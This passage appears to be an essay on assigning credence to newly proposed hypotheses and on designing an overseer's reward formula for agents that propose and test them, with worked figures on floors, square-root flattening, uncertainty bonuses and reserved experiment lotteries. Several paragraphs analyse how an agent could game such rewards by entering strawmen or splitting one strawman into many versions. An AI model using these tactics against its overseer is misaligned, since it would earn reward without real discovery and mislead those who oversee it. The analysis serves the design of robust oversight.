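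Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, work out a rule for moving credence from the catch-all to a new hypothesis without changing the ratios between the older ones. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. The inspector considers two hypotheses, that the kitchen is careful (each dish has a 1% chance of infection) or careless (20%). All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of 0.00032 even if the kitchen is careless. The inspector then thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result.

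Suppose the third hypothesis gets a prior of 0.001 from the catch-all and the first two share the rest equally. If the five old results count, Bayes' rule raises the third hypothesis's credence to 0.86, because those results had a probability of 1 under that hypothesis. The low prior does little harm here because the evidence already exists. If only new results count, as under the registration rule, the third hypothesis stays at 0.001, and it needs five more positive tests before its credence exceeds that of the careless-kitchen hypothesis.

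Philosophers disagree about whether a new hypothesis should get credit for explaining old results. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives it full credit, and relies on a prior that favours shorter hypotheses to limit the credence of those that merely copy the data. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, give new hypotheses no credit for old data. They prove that without some such restriction, a Bayesian who keeps accepting new hypotheses may never settle on the true one, even after someone has proposed it.

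Sterkenburg and de Heide give the example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The correct hypothesis is already in the pool, but new ones keep arriving, each of which gives tails a probability of 1 on the next toss. If every newcomer gets a credence slightly above 0.1, the forecast for tails is also above 0.1 each time one arrives, so the forecasts never converge on the right value. Limiting the newcomers' priors isn't enough if they get credit for old data, because a newcomer can be designed to fit that data. After ten tosses, a newcomer that gives the past results a probability of 1 typically needs a prior of just 0.005 to reach a credence of 0.1. Sterkenburg and de Heide therefore limit the total prior available to newcomers and also start each one as though it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the existing pool did.

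The philosopher John Earman objected that if each new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all, less and less remains for later ones. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new hypothesis takes half of what remains, the first gets 0.05 and the tenth gets 0.0001, whatever their merits. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the catch-all's credence unspecified, but a reward formula needs a number. An overseer can slow the decline by giving the nth new hypothesis 0.1 / (n × (n + 1)). The first still gets 0.05, the tenth gets 0.0009, and the total never exceeds 0.1.

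None of these rules specifies how large the catch-all should be or how much of it a particular new hypothesis should receive. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) proposes a general rule for someone who learns of new possibilities and new evidence at the same time. The rule requires the new credences to follow from some extension of the old ones to the larger set of possibilities, but many extensions would meet this requirement.

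An overseer could estimate the missing credences from past research by taking 100 settled questions and checking how often the answer was absent from the first hypotheses that people proposed. If it was absent in 10 cases, 0.1 is a reasonable credence for the catch-all. The share of past hypotheses added later that proved true gives a starting credence for the next new hypothesis, and a judge could adjust it.

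### Raising the weights of improbable hypotheses

Even with a sensible starting credence, a new hypothesis may go untested for too long. An overseer could give improbable hypotheses more weight than their credence implies. One method is a floor, which treats every credence below, say, 0.01 as 0.01. A second is flattening, which takes the square root of every credence and rescales the results to add up to 1. A third is an uncertainty bonus, where the overseer uses a high estimate instead of the average when several judges disagree about a rival.

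The next table shows the expected gain of a decisive test under each method. In the last row, the judges agree about the strawman, but their estimates for the new idea range from 0.001 to 0.05.

| Weights | New idea with a credence of 0.001 | Strawman with a credence of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged credences | 0.011 bits | 0.00002 bits |
| Floor of 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 0.081 bits |
| Square roots | 0.20 bits | 0.011 bits |
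| Highest estimate | 0.29 bits | 0.00002 bits |

The floor removes the difference between the strawman and the new idea. Square roots preserve some of it but raise the reward for the strawman about 530-fold, compared with 17-fold for the new idea. No formula that uses only the credence can avoid this problem, because it must give a strawman and a good new idea the same reward if they have the same credence.

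Flattening also restores the incentive to write the same strawman in several versions. If ten versions split a credence of 0.01 equally, their combined weight after the overseer takes square roots is 0.24, compared with 0.091 for the single original. Refuting all ten in one run earns 0.40 bits instead of 0.14.

The results are even worse under realised gain, which depends on the test's outcome. For example, the weight of a rival with a credence of 0.01 might rise to 0.091.

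| | Weight of 0.01 | Weight of 0.091 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain of a decisive test | 0.081 bits | 0.44 bits |
| Realised gain if the test refutes the rival | 0.0145 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Realised gain if the test vindicates it | 6.64 bits | 3.45 bits |
| Average realised gain for an agent that gives the rival even odds | 3.33 bits | 1.80 bits |

Flattening the credences multiplies the reward for refuting a strawman by almost ten, and nearly halves the average reward for an agent that has good reason to think the overseer is underrating the rival. An overseer who uses realised gain should therefore not flatten the credences.

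The bonus for uncertainty uses more information than the credence alone, so it can separate strawmen from new ideas if judges agree about the strawmen and disagree about the new ideas. But judges trained on the same literature may all dismiss an unfamiliar mechanism, which then gets no bonus, while a strawman that fools one judge in five gets a large one. An overseer worried about strawmen would use the judges' lowest estimate, and one worried about missing a discovery would use the highest, so the same disagreement can't be used to guard against both.

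### Setting experiments aside

The overseer could instead leave the reward formula unchanged and reserve a share of the laboratory's experiments, such as one in ten, for hypotheses with low credences. This reserve would waste at most a tenth of the experiments, even if all of those hypotheses were strawmen, whereas flattened weights do not limit how many experiments go to strawmen.

The value of the reserve depends on whether the credences are biased. Ten decisive tests of unrelated hypotheses, each with a credence of 0.01, have about a 10% chance of finding at least one that is true if that credence is right. If the right credence is 0.05, the chance is about 40%.

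A lottery is a reasonable way to choose hypotheses for the reserve. The forum post *Randomness in Science* describes Zollman's 2009 model of scientific publishing, in which journals did best by publishing relatively few papers, chosen at random from those above a quality threshold. In a similar lottery for experiments, a judge would only have to exclude obvious strawmen, and an agent would gain nothing by making an admitted rival sound more plausible. An agent could still gain by entering many rivals, so the overseer should limit each agent to one entry per question. The agent should also get no reward for a refutation in these tests, because that would give it a reason to enter strawmen.

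Alternatively, the overseer could give the reserved time to experiments with randomly chosen settings. These need no judge, and the agent can't influence them by writing hypotheses. They can also reveal that every hypothesis in the pool is wrong, which a test between two hypotheses isn't designed to do. But they are an inefficient way to test any particular new idea. If a new hypothesis differs from the established laws in only one twentieth of the possible settings, it takes 14 random experiments to have an even chance of trying one of those settings. A small share of random experiments may also be too little to prevent a narrow view of the world. The theory-driven scientists in Dubova and colleagues' simulations already chose a tenth of their experiments at random, and they still did worse than those who chose all their experiments at random.

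Testing improbable hypotheses directly also produces evidence about the credences themselves. An overseer who only runs experiments with a high expected gain rarely finds out whether hypotheses rated at 0.001 are true more often than that. If the overseer reserves one experiment in ten for such hypotheses, 3,000 experiments would include 300 tests of them. If the credences are right, the chance of three or more successes is less than 1%, so that many would be strong evidence that the judge underrates new ideas. The tests would have to be very reliable, because a false positive rate of 1% would by itself produce about three successes. The overseer should therefore repeat any test that appears to succeed before raising any credences.
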